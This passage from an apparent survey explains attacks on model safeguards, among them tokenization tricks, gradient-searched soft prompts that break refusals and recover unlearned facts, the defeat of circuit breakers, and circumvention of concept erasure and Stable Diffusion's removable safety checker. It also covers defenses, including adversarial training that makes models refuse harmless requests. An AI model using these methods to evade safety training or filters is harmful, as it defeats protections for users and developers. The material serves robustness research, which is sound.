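Most users of hosted models cannot submit tokens directly. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for testing model robustness, notes that hosted services usually hide the tokenizer and accept only strings. This also limits attacks such as GCG, which searches over tokens to find a suffix for the prompt. The suffix is useful against such a service only if some text produces exactly those tokens. Earlier test software checked the suffix by itself and so missed merges between the suffix and the words next to it. Correcting this and similar errors raised attack success rates by up to 28% on some models, with the same weights and the same attack.

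People who can only type still have some influence over how the tokenizer splits their text, because they choose the spelling. *Phonetic Perturbations Reveal Tokenizer-Rooted Safety Gaps in LLMs* (Aswal and Jaiswal, 2025) studies misspellings that keep a word's sound, like those in text messages. When words that matter for safety are misspelled this way, the tokenizer splits them into harmless-looking pieces. This splitting is canonical for the misspelled text, so an interface that accepts only text does not prevent it.

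Typed text can also produce tokens that the developer meant to reserve for the chat template. On common chat tokenizers, typing the characters of a speaker marker may produce the real marker. *Nameless Tokenization* (2026) proposes a tokenizer that turns such characters into ordinary text. The setting developers usually recommend for this does not suppress reserved tokens that are not labeled as special in the model's files.

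### Retokenizing every input

The obvious fix is to convert incoming tokens to text and run the standard tokenizer on that text. The server must do this itself. It forces every input back into $g(T)$, in the notation of the first section, so the attacker can no longer choose how the text is split.

Geh and colleagues point out that the repair is lossless only if tokens and strings correspond one to one, which they often don't. Gemma 2, for example, has two different tokens for the letter "q". The researchers counted 8,381 pairs of tokens with the same text in Gemma 2, 121,995 in OLMo 2 and 309,862 in Llama 3. These duplicates can harm honest clients, whose tokens may come back changed, but they don't let a noncanonical splitting through, because the tokenizer gives whatever text the server recovers only one splitting. Reserved markers are a more serious gap, because a tokenizer that turns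 typed markers into real ones will also restore reserved markers after the server converts them to text.

Some customers have good reasons to work with tokens. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* describes a problem in reinforcement learning, where a developer trains a model on its own output. The model may write "HAVING" as [H, AVING]. If the software stores only the text and tokenizes it again, it may get [HAV, ING] and train on a sequence the model never produced, which can make training unstable. vLLM now lets clients ask for the exact token IDs along with the text.

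The same example shows that models write noncanonical tokens even without an attacker. Those tokens become context for the rest of the reply, and retokenizing the user's input doesn't change them. In preliminary experiments reported in *Weird Re-Tokenization, Symmetries and Compression*, the odds that the next word would be noncanonical rose by a factor of 1.9 to 3.2 with each noncanonical token.

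An older defense, also called "retokenization", does nearly the opposite. *SafeDecoding* (2024) describes it as randomly skipping some BPE merges, so that "breaking" might become [break, ing]. The server itself therefore moves the input away from the canonical tokenization. Geh and colleagues' random-sampling test suggests that this could weaken refusals of plainly worded requests.

### When the attacker runs the model

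Someone who has downloaded the weights can ignore these server rules, pass any token IDs to the model and read its probabilities, which is all the search needs.

Alternative splittings affect unlearning as well as refusals. *The Tokens Remember* (Baser, Nawal and colleagues, 2026) tested six methods for editing or removing facts, on five models and six datasets. The methods it focused on change only the weights that carry a fact. Developers find these weights using the canonical tokenization, but another splitting of the same text can take a different path through the model. In the paper's tests, 38.6% of alternative splittings brought back the original answer.

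An attacker doesn't know in advance which answers date from before the edit. Baser and colleagues built an attack that uses the released model and its internal activations, without the original model or any training data. It looks for splittings whose internal representation is moderately similar to that of the canonical splitting, because the edit still applies when the two are too similar and the fact is lost when they are too different. The original answer was among the attack's top five guesses 74.5% of the time.

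They also tried to fix this by finding the splittings that got around an edit and including them in the next edit. Fewer splittings got around the edit afterward, but the model's knowledge of neighboring facts changed more. Fine-tuning the model to suppress a fact held up better against other splittings than targeted editing did, but its side effects were 5.2 times as large.

### Training on varied splittings

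A developer could instead train the model on many splittings of each text, so that the protection is in the weights. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to answer questions about the letters in words. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model got 94% right. Random splittings cut its accuracy to about 64%, and splittings chosen by Geh and colleagues' search method cut it to 6.1%. A copy fine-tuned on evenly sampled splittings still got 69.6% right when attacked with the search method. It was about as accurate as the first model on text split the canonical way, and it took no more compute to run.

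Questions about letters are unusually sensitive to how a word is split, so the effect may be smaller for other questions. The result still bears on Geh and colleagues' suggestion that developers may have to build safety into pretraining to fix the problem. When Steger and colleagues varied the splittings in pretraining alone, using a very small model, robustness improved only mildly. Fine-tuning, which takes far less compute, produced most of the overall gain.

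Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, found a similar benefit from fine-tuning on varied splittings, using ordinary benchmarks in 27 languages. Random splittings reduced the performance of Llama 3.1 8B by an average of 23.8%, Qwen3 8B by 11.4% and Gemma 3 12B by 9.9%. Performance in English was comparatively stable. Fine-tuning on varied splittings of English text alone made the models more robust in other languages too.

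Neither study measured refusals, and a model can learn to give the same correct answer for every splitting without learning to give the same refusal. *Weird Re-Tokenization, Symmetries and Compression* lists this kind of training as an open question for safety. It is also unclear whether the largest current models are as sensitive to splitting as the small models in these experiments.

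## Soft prompts and direct access to embeddings

Retokenizing works because every sequence of tokens spells some text. An attacker who feeds embeddings directly to the model isn't limited to text, since most vectors don't correspond to any token. In 2024 Schwinn and colleagues showed how to search these vectors for soft prompts that overcome refusal training and unlearning. The attacker needs to read the model's weights but doesn't change them.

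### Searching with gradients

The attack leaves the embeddings of the harmful request alone and appends a few adjustable ones. It then tunes these until the model is likely to begin its reply with a chosen target, usually a short agreement to help. Let $e$ be the embeddings of the request, $s$ the soft prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_m$ the tokens of the target. The search minimizes the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \ln P(y_i \mid e, s, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}),$$

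which is low when the model gives every target token a high probability. Each step applies the update

$$s_{t+1} = s_t - \alpha \,\text{sign}\big(\nabla \mathcal{L}(s_t)\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla \mathcal{L}$ gives, for each number in the soft prompt, how fast the loss rises as that number increases. The sign function keeps only the sign of each rate, so every number moves by the same amount $\alpha$, down if the rate is positive and up if it is negative. Schwinn and colleagues tried five update rules and found this one the most stable. They set no limit on how far the numbers could move.

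An individual attack finds a separate soft prompt for each request. A universal attack finds one soft prompt for $N$ requests together by minimizing their average loss:

$$\min_s \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}_j(s).$$

The attacker can then attach the result to requests that played no part in the search.

GCG also computes a gradient, but it can only swap whole tokens, and the gradient poorly predicts the effect of such large changes. It therefore uses the gradient to shortlist replacements, then runs the model on many of them to see which help. For a 20-token suffix in Llama 3.1 8B, there are about 2.6 million possible single replacements, and an improvement may require several at once. Individual embedding attacks needed nine steps on average to get the model to agree, and Schwinn and colleagues describe them as four orders of magnitude faster than comparable token attacks.

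### Results against refusal training

Schwinn and colleagues attacked Llama 2, Vicuna, Mistral and Llama Guard, four open-weight models with about 7 billion parameters each. Their main measure was cumulative success, which counts a request as answered if any reply during the search is harmful. Individual attacks reached 100% on every model except Vicuna, where the lowest result was 99.4%. Universal attacks came close to 100% on all four models when the researchers kept half of the requests out of the search for testing.

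The researchers compared a universal soft prompt for Llama 2 with fine-tuning the model to stop refusing. After 50 iterations, fine-tuning succeeded on 88.8% of new requests. The soft prompt matched that rate after 30 iterations and reached 93.6% after 90, while using less memory. Training it required only requests and an agreeable opening for the answers, with no examples of harmful answers. The researchers tested only one fine-tuning setup, so others might need fewer iterations or less memory.

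These success rates come from a keyword test, which counts a reply as harmful if it contains no standard refusal phrase. Schwinn and colleagues found that replies from models under attack were at least as fluent as normal ones, and a separate classifier rated them significantly more toxic for three of the four models. But they did not check whether the answers were correct.

Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking*, found that keyword tests count empty or repetitive replies as successful attacks and miss harmful answers that include a refusal phrase. Li and colleagues therefore ranked attacks by the verdicts of language-model judges.

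Li and colleagues' attack shifts the embeddings of the request itself, with a penalty for moving far from the originals, instead of appending a soft prompt. Schwinn and colleagues had avoided this because they expected it to degrade the replies, but Li and colleagues found that most replies stayed on topic. Across four models and two collections of harmful requests, the new attack succeeded more often than appended soft prompts and two attacks that search over tokens.

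Shifting the embeddings of a harmful request could stop these models from refusing it. In every case, the nearest token to each shifted embedding was still the original one, so converting the input back to text recovered the request exactly.

### Recovering unlearned knowledge

Schwinn and colleagues also attacked a version of Llama 2 7B that other researchers had fine-tuned to forget Harry Potter. They wrote 55 questions with short answers and made sure no target reply contained the answer. The best attack used a universal soft prompt and decoded text from the model's intermediate layers. When they decoded text from only the final layer, the best result was 25.5%.

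| Model and method | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Original model, one answer each | 34.5% |
| Unlearned model, one answer each | 3.6% |
| Unlearned model, 100 random samples each | 27.8% |
| Unlearned model, best embedding attack | 30.9% |
| Unlearned model, embedding attack plus sampling | 38.2% |

The second test used TOFU, a set of facts about invented authors. Researchers teach a model these facts and then try to remove them, so they know the model did not learn them anywhere else. Schwinn and colleagues measured the word overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones on a scale from 0 to 1. After unlearning by two methods, answers to ordinary prompts scored 0.28 and 0.26. Embedding attacks raised the scores to between 0.49 and 0.54, although they targeted the same generic opening for every question.

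### Counting any success over many tries

The Harry Potter table compares one answer per question with many. For $n$ questions, the cumulative success rate is

$$\text{CU} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta_i,$$

where $\delta_i$ is 1 if at least one reply to question $i$ contains the right answer. If each try has an independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $m$ tries is $1-(1-p)^m$. A 1% chance per try therefore becomes 63% over 100 tries.

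Random sampling alone raised the unlearned model's score from 3.6% to 27.8%, so repeated tries may account for much of the gain from the embedding attack. The combined score of 38.2% does not mean that the unlearned model knows more than the original, because the original had only one try per question. The refusal results also depended on which replies counted. In one configuration on Llama 2, the success rate was 68.5% when only the first reply to begin with the target counted, and 100% when any reply during the search counted.

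Schwinn and colleagues defend the cumulative measure by arguing that a model should not reveal sensitive information even once, however often someone asks. This makes sense if the attacker can recognize the right answer, as someone guessing a password can. But an attacker who cannot tell which of a hundred replies is correct has learned much less.

### When the soft prompt contains the answer

A soft prompt can also carry information into the model. In *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) optimized soft prompts to produce the complete correct answer instead of a generic opening. They tested seven unlearning methods on TOFU with Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and counted how many embeddings they had to append to get each answer.

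The average was about three for every model. On Llama 2, it was 2.95 for the model that had learned the facts, between 3.06 and 3.40 for the unlearned versions, and 3.07 for the original model, which had never seen the invented authors. None of the differences was statistically significant, so the test could not distinguish the unlearned models from the original.

Chen and colleagues then used soft prompts to make models write strings of random characters, which almost certainly appeared nowhere in the training data. One embedding was enough for 150 characters, and ten were enough for more than 400. This is possible because an embedding has room for far more information than a text token. A random string of 150 characters, drawn from a set of 94, holds about 983 bits of information. A token from Llama 3.1 8B's vocabulary holds about 17 bits, so a text prompt would need at least 58 tokens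 to single out one such string. An embedding of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each has room for 65,536 bits.

Chen and colleagues conclude that soft prompts are too powerful to audit unlearning. That follows for a search whose target includes the answer, but it is less clear for the earlier experiments, because Schwinn and colleagues kept the answers out of their targets. Their strongest evidence comes from a universal soft prompt that they fitted to a quarter of the Harry Potter questions. With that prompt, the model answered 28.6% of the remaining questions correctly. An auditor could strengthen the test by running the same search on a model that never learned the material, since any correct answers from that model must come from guesswork or from the soft prompt.

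### Circuit breakers

A defense that acts on the model's internal representations might work however the input arrives. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, based their method on this idea. They fine-tune a copy of a model so that harmful text no longer produces the representations that the original used to write it. Let $h$ be the original model's representation of a text and $h'$ the copy's. For a harmful text $x_s$ and a harmless text $x_r$, the training loss is

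$$\mathcal{L} = c_s \max\big(0, \cos(h(x_s), h'(x_s))\big) + c_r \,\lVert h(x_r) - h'(x_r) \rVert.$$

The cosine is 1 when two representations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The first term pushes the copy's representations of harmful text away from the original's, and the second keeps those of harmless text where they were. Training starts with most of the weight on the first term and gradually shifts it to the second. The harmful examples contain only the reply, because including the user's request might make the original model refuse, which would mask the representations that training is meant to change. If an attack later gets the finished model to begin a harmful reply, the model should produce nonsense instead of continuing it.

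The first three rows below are attack success rates from Zou and colleagues. The last two come from *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, in which Schwinn and Geisler (2024) tested the same protected models.

| Attack | Mistral 7B, refusal training | Mistral 7B, circuit breakers | Llama 3 8B, refusal training | Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
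| GCG | 88.7% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Embedding attack | 92.1% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Embedding attack, improved search | – | 57.2% | – | 51.7% |
| Improved search, 20 replies per request | – | 100% | – | 100% |

Schwinn and Geisler doubted the original figures because in other fields an attack that can change a continuous input without limit should always succeed, so a low success rate suggested a weak search. They switched to signed gradients and a more sensible starting point, which raised the success rate by about 42 percentage points on each model with no extra computation. The rest of the increase came from generating 20 replies to each request during the search and counting the attack as successful if any reply was harmful. They checked some of the automatic judge's verdicts by hand and concluded that it probably had not overestimated the attack's success.

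The same attack succeeded every time against three models without circuit breakers, so it cannot show whether circuit breakers add any protection. It does show that the circuit-breaker models' apparent resistance to embedding attacks came from how Zou and colleagues had tested them. Zou and colleagues had called an attacker who can manipulate embeddings "unrealistically strong", and Schwinn and Geisler agree for proprietary models. But Nasr and colleagues later defeated circuit breakers with adaptive text attacks as well. Monitors that read a model's internal activations can also fail against an attacker who optimizes embeddings.

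### Training on perturbed embeddings

Developers can also use embedding attacks to train a model. In adversarial training, the developer uses an attack to search for inputs that make the current model misbehave, trains the model to behave well on them, and repeats. An earlier method, R2D2, used GCG as the attack, which took a very large amount of compute. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) replaced GCG with a search over embeddings. They call this method continuous adversarial training, or CAT.

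Let $x$ be the embeddings of a harmful request, $\hat{y}$ a harmful reply and $y$ a refusal. The attack finds the most damaging perturbation within a distance $\epsilon$ of each embedding:

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\lVert \delta_i \rVert \le \epsilon} \ln P_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x + \delta).$$

Training then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make the refusal more likely than the harmful reply under that perturbation:

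$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[\ln P_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x+\delta^*) - \ln P_\theta(y \mid x+\delta^*)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\ln P_\theta(y_u \mid x_u)\big].$$

The last term trains the model on ordinary questions $x_u$ and answers $y_u$. Without it, the model could reach a low loss by refusing everything.

R2D2 ran the model forward 2,565 times and backward 5 times to produce one adversarial example, and CAT needed 10 passes in each direction. Over a full training run, R2D2 used at least 299 times as much computation. On Zephyr 7B, CAT also worked better against PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewording a request until the target complies. PAIR succeeded 10% of the time after CAT and 40% after R2D2. On two other models, Phi-3-mini and Mistral 7B, PAIR still succeeded often after CAT. A variant called CAPO, which discourages the model from drifting from its original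 behavior and so needs no ordinary conversations in its training data, stopped every attack that Xhonneux and colleagues tried on Phi-3-mini. Their tests used only 40 requests. When they fine-tuned one model the same way but without the perturbations, it became no more robust.

It is not obvious why this works against typed attacks. Xhonneux and colleagues limited each perturbation to between 5% and 10% of the average size of an embedding, which is probably too little to turn one token's embedding into another's. Fu and Wang (2026) offer a partial explanation in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*. They studied linear transformers, a simplified kind of model, inferring a linear rule from examples in the prompt. They proved an upper limit on the error an attacker can cause by altering those examples before they are embedded.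 The limit falls as the perturbations allowed during training grow.

The limit also depends on how unevenly the embedding matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. Fu and Wang therefore modified CAT to penalize uneven stretching. In tests on six language models, this gave a better balance between robustness and usefulness. The proof covers only the simplified models.

Latent adversarial training perturbs a model's internal activations, sometimes along with its input embeddings. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues perturbed four layers at once, on the theory that a model represents concepts more abstractly there. When they combined this with embedding perturbations on Llama 3 8B, GCG's success rate fell from 19.7% to 0.9% and PAIR's from 8.9% to 3.3%. The model's score on MMLU, a broad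 test of knowledge, dropped from 63.8% to 61.3%. They could still get some harmful answers by phrasing the request as a question about history.

The method also made unlearning somewhat more durable. Sheshadri and colleagues removed knowledge of hazardous biology and cybersecurity from Zephyr 7B, then retrained the model repeatedly on two examples of the removed material. The retraining restored an average of 74.7% of the lost performance after ordinary unlearning and 59.9% after unlearning with latent perturbations.

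### Reworded requests and excessive refusals

CAT did worse in later tests. *MixAT* (2025) counts a request as answered if any of seven methods succeeds, including simply asking, GCG and PAIR. By this measure, models trained with CAT answered most requests.

| Model | CAT: GCG succeeds | CAT: PAIR succeeds | CAT: any method succeeds | *MixAT*: any method succeeds | Harmless requests answered, CAT | Harmless requests answered, *MixAT* |
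|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 12.5% | 55.0% | 67.5% | 15.0% | 50.0% | 74.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.5% | 70.0% | 82.5% | 25.0% | 48.4% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 5.0% | 72.5% | 92.5% | 15.0% | 52.4% | 40.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 12.5% | 65.0% | 82.5% | 7.5% | 42.0% | 47.2% |

CAT protects a small region around the wording in its training data, and rewording a request can move it far outside that region. The method in *MixAT* therefore paraphrases about half of the harmful requests before perturbing their embeddings. This made the models much more robust at a similar cost. Training Zephyr 7B cost about \$11 in computing time, compared with \$20 for CAT and \$192 for R2D2.

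But the trained models also refused many harmless requests. The last two columns of the table are based on 250 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and the original models answered at least 98% of them. Xhonneux and colleagues had already noticed that models can learn to refuse requests because of their style instead of their subject. Most of the harmful requests in the training data were blunt commands. The R2D2 model refused when commanded to tell a story, but it would explain how to build a bomb if asked politely.

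Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, address another weakness. CAT minimizes the average loss, so a few requests that still work can get lost among many that no longer do. Their method, WARDEN, replaces the average of the losses $\mathcal{L}_1, \dots, \mathcal{L}_n$ with

$$\tau \ln\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{\mathcal{L}_i/\tau}\right).$$

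The formula gives a value close to the average loss when $\tau$ is large and close to the largest loss when $\tau$ is small. For losses of 1 and 5, which average 3, it gives 4.3 at $\tau = 1$. WARDEN adjusts $\tau$ during training.

On Mistral 7B, WARDEN reduced the average attack success rate from 10% to about 5.7% when added to CAT, and from 44.1% to 20.6% when added to CAPO. One version brought the rate on Llama 3 8B to zero, but the resulting model answered only 65% of a set of simple harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues did not test PAIR, which was the most successful attack on CAT in every row of the table above.

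These studies perturb embeddings in training but test mainly against text attacks. They keep the perturbations small, but a client who can send arbitrary embeddings can make them any size. A model may therefore do well in these tests and still fail against the unlimited search that defeated circuit breakers.

### Who can send embeddings

Anyone who runs a model locally can send it embeddings. Hugging Face's Transformers library accepts them in place of token IDs. Chen and colleagues built their attack with LLMart, a published library for producing adversarial prompts. Researchers use a similar search to find learned embeddings for image generators.

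Whether remote users can submit embeddings depends on the server. vLLM's option to accept prompt embeddings is meant for trusted users, and a 2025 flaw showed one reason for the restriction. According to NIST's *CVE-2025-62164 Detail*, versions from 0.10.2 up to but not including 0.11.1 loaded embeddings from clients without sufficient checks. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-62164* explains that PyTorch, the library vLLM used to read the data, had stopped checking one compressed format by default. A malicious file in that format could cause writes outside its assigned memory, crash the server and perhaps run the attacker's code. OSV's *CVE-2025-62164* (2025) rates the flaw's severity at 8.8 out of 10. Red Hat says clients could reach the affected route without logging in, while OSV's score is based on an attacker with a basic account.

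This was a conventional software flaw, but a soft prompt can work without one. A soft prompt can be a valid file, so it would pass stricter format checks.

An attacker also needs gradients to find a soft prompt efficiently, and a server normally returns only the model's output. If the server runs an open-weight model, the attacker can search on a downloaded copy and send the resulting soft prompt to the server. Since the attacker could also use the copy directly, the server is worth attacking mainly if it has hardware the attacker lacks or connects the model to private documents or tools. With a closed model, the attacker would have to search by trial and error.

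An operator that accepts embeddings could convert them to the nearest tokens and run a text filter on the result. The filter would catch a request that is harmful in plain words, but it would check a different input from the one the model receives. Li and colleagues showed that two inputs with the same nearest tokens can get opposite responses. The operator could also give the model the nearest tokens' embeddings instead of the client's. That would stop their attack, but it would ruin embeddings from an image encoder, which are not supposed to match any token. A filter on the model's reply avoids this problem because it leaves the embeddings unchanged.

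### Why not just fine-tune?

A common objection to research on embedding attacks is that anyone with the weights could fine-tune the model instead. This is largely right as a point about security. Fine-tuning can remove refusals permanently, and Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* that even entirely harmless training examples can weaken a chat model's safety training.

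Embedding attacks are more useful as a test of what a model still contains. They take little compute and don't change the weights, so the result applies to the model the developer released. By contrast, if an unlearned model answers correctly after someone fine-tunes it on the forgotten subject, it may have relearned the answer from the new examples. A soft prompt can also supply an answer, as Chen and colleagues showed, but an auditor can guard against this by leaving the answer out of the target, testing on new questions and repeating the search on a model that never learned the subject.

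An attack that succeeds under those conditions is good evidence that the model still has the knowledge, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone, because the search may have been poor. For example, the embedding attack on Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers succeeded 9.6% of the time until Schwinn and Geisler improved the search and allowed more tries.

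## Image generators whose safeguards depend on the text encoder

Soft prompts work on image generators too. These models use a text encoder to turn the written prompt into embeddings, and a separate network generates the image from them. Developers have tried to remove subjects such as nudity, or a living artist's style, mostly by changing how the model responds to certain words. An attacker who supplies embeddings directly, or who starts generation from an existing image, doesn't need those words.

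### From prompt to picture

*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2022) described the design behind Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator that Stability AI released in August 2022. One network compresses a picture into a much smaller grid of numbers, called a latent, and another turns a latent back into a picture. In Stable Diffusion, the latent for a 512-by-512-pixel picture has 16,384 numbers.

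A third network, the denoiser, does the drawing. During training, the developers add random noise $\epsilon$ to the latents of real pictures. The denoiser $\epsilon_\theta$ receives the noisy latent $z_t$, the step number $t$ and the embeddings $c$ of the picture's caption, and learns to predict the noise:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) \rVert^2 .$$

To make a new picture, the software starts from a latent of pure noise, $z_T$. The denoiser predicts the noise and the software removes part of it. This process repeats, often for about 50 steps. Models that work this way are called diffusion models.

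Stable Diffusion's text encoder comes from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. It looks up a word embedding for each token, as a language model does, and then revises these embeddings in light of one another to produce $c$. The denoiser reads $c$ through cross-attention:

$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V, \qquad Q = W_Q\,\varphi(z_t),\quad K = W_K\,c,\quad V = W_V\,c,$$

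where $\varphi(z_t)$ is the denoiser's current representation of the picture and $d$ is the length of each query and key. Every position in the picture has a query in $Q$, and every token has a key in $K$ and a value in $V$. The better a position's query matches a token's key, the more of that token's value the position receives. A region where a dog is forming might therefore take most of its information from the word "dog". The prompt affects the picture only through $W_K$ and $W_V$.

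The software also exaggerates the prompt's influence. At each step, the denoiser makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and the software uses

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t) + \alpha\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t)\big), \qquad \alpha > 1.$$

This is called classifier-free guidance. The denoiser has two inputs that someone could choose, the embeddings $c$ and the starting latent $z_T$. A person who types a prompt can choose only embeddings that the encoder produces from text, and a random number generator normally supplies $z_T$.

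### A filter that users could leave out

Stable Diffusion's original safety checker examined finished pictures. Its developers did not document it, so Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out its design from the code. CLIP's image encoder turned the picture into an embedding, and the checker measured its similarity to 17 fixed embeddings of unwanted concepts. If the similarity to any concept exceeded that concept's threshold, the user got a black image. Three further embeddings represented depictions of children, and a match with any of them made the other thresholds stricter.

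The developers published the forbidden concepts only as embeddings, partly to spare users the explicit words. Rando and colleagues encoded a long list of candidate words, compared them with the published embeddings and recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly. All the concepts were sexual, so the checker ignored violence and gore. It also missed some sexual images, because unrelated details in a picture move its embedding away from the forbidden concept. One sexual prompt with such details got past the checker about half the time.

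Like other output filters, the checker works the same way however the request arrives. But anyone who runs the model on their own computer can delete the call to the checker. According to one online tutorial from 2022, this takes five seconds. The developers had released the model to researchers without the checker, and added it three days before the public release.

Stability AI then tried removing explicit pictures from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, which took 150,000 hours of processor time to train. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) gave versions 1.4 and 2.0 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures. A nudity detector found exposed body parts in 796 pictures from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0. Gandikota and colleagues proposed concept erasure as an alternative that needs less computation and leaves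 users no separate filter to delete.

### Erasure by negative guidance

Their method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), starts from a formula for the pictures the edited model should produce. Let $P_{\theta^*}(x)$ be the probability that the original model draws picture $x$, and $P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)$ the probability that $x$ shows the concept $c$. The edited model should follow

$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)^{\eta}},$$

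so a picture becomes less likely the more clearly it shows the concept. The number $\eta$ sets the strength of the effect. Taking logarithms and gradients, and applying Bayes' rule, turns this into a target for the denoiser's prediction when the prompt is $c$:

$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) \leftarrow \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t) - \eta\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t)\big].$$

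The right-hand side resembles the guidance formula, except that the minus sign steers the picture away from the prompt. A frozen copy of the original model computes the target, and fine-tuning makes the edited model match it. The method needs only the concept's name, because the model generates its own training examples.

One version, ESD-x, changes only the cross-attention weights. It removes Van Gogh's style when the prompt names him and has little effect on other artists' styles. Another, ESD-u, changes the remaining layers. Gandikota and colleagues recommend it for removing nudity, which can appear even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

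*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* states that ESD "cannot be circumvented" even by someone who has the weights, because it changes the weights themselves. This leaves no separate component to delete, but the training target applies only when the prompt is $c$, the text that names the erased concept.

### Erasure by solving an equation

A second team with the same lead author replaced fine-tuning with a direct calculation. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, edit $W_K$ and $W_V$, the matrices that read the prompt. Let $E$ be the set of embeddings to erase and $P$ the set to preserve. Each erased embedding $c_i$ gets a substitute output $v_i^*$. For an artist's name, this could be the output that the old matrix $W^{\text{old}}$ gives for the word "art". The new matrix should solve

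$$\min_W \sum_{c_i \in E} \lVert W c_i - v_i^* \rVert^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P} \lVert W c_j - W^{\text{old}} c_j \rVert^2 .$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the answer in one step:

$$W = W^{\text{old}} + \sum_{c_i \in E} \big(v_i^* - W^{\text{old}} c_i\big)\, c_i^T A^{-1}, \qquad A = \sum_{c \,\in\, E \cup P} c\,c^T ,$$

where $E \cup P$ means both sets together.

The edit, which uses a method called UCE, takes less than a minute. UCE could erase 100 artists at once with little loss of image quality, but erasing 500 badly damaged the model's images.

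The formula also shows which embeddings the edit misses. The sum is the only change to the matrix, and when the new matrix acts on an embedding $e$, each term of the sum contributes in proportion to $c_i^T A^{-1} e$. If this number is zero for every erased concept, the model responds to $e$ exactly as it did before. Each erased concept adds one such condition. An embedding in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 768 numbers, so erasing one concept leaves the response unchanged for a 767-dimensional space of embeddings. The calculation doesn't prevent some of them from evoking the erased concept.

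### A learned word for an erased concept

Textual inversion, a technique for personalizing image generators, gives attackers a way to find such embeddings. Suppose someone wants pictures of their own dog. They collect a few photographs and search for a new word embedding $v$ that makes the model draw that dog:

$$v_* = \arg\min_v \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c(v), t) \rVert^2 ,$$

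where $c(v)$ is the encoder's output for a prompt that contains the new word. This is the loss from the model's original training, but the weights stay fixed and only $v$ changes.

In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) applied the technique to models whose developers had erased a concept, and called the attack Concept Inversion. The attacker has the weights, some example pictures and moderate computing power, but is not allowed to change the model. The researchers attacked all seven erasure methods for Stable Diffusion that they could find as of September 2023. For each of ten everyday objects, they generated 500 pictures and counted how often an image classifier recognized the object.

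| Method | What it does | Object recognized when named | Object recognized with a learned word |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Stable Diffusion 1.4) | – | 77.9% | – |
| ESD | Trains the model away from the concept | 0.2% | 60.1% |
| UCE | Calculates new cross-attention weights | 2.9% | 59.4% |
| Ablating Concepts | Trains the model to draw something else instead | 0.04% | 45.5% |
| Forget-Me-Not | Suppresses attention to the concept's name | 3.9% | 44.6% |
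| Selective Amnesia | Trains the model to forget, while protecting important weights | 10.6% | 40.3% |
| Negative Prompt | Steers away from the concept during generation | 28.6% | 76.2% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, medium strength | Steers away more selectively during generation | 23.0% | 79.5% |

The average recognition rate for two film stars rose from 8.15% to 67.13%. Human judges used a five-point scale to rate how well pictures matched an erased artist's style, and their average rating rose from 1.31 to 3.7.

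The averages combine very different results for different objects. ESD blocked every object almost completely when the prompt named it, but learned words brought back churches in 87.4% of pictures and golf balls in only 28.6%. Against Forget-Me-Not, the attack never recovered churches or English springers. Pham and colleagues noticed that some models that resisted the attack also drew unrelated subjects badly, so these models may have been damaged rather than well protected.

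Pham and colleagues think that these methods act as input filters. The developers had tested their models on the concept's name and similar prompts, and the edits work on those prompts, but the models can still draw the concept. The results for ESD support this. The models in the object test used ESD-u, which changes the layers outside cross-attention, yet training had still taught them to avoid the concept only in response to its name. The researchers also found that words learned on an erased model made the original Stable Diffusion draw the same concept, which would be surprising if the attack relied on a quirk that erasure had introduced.

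### Could the learned word contain the picture?

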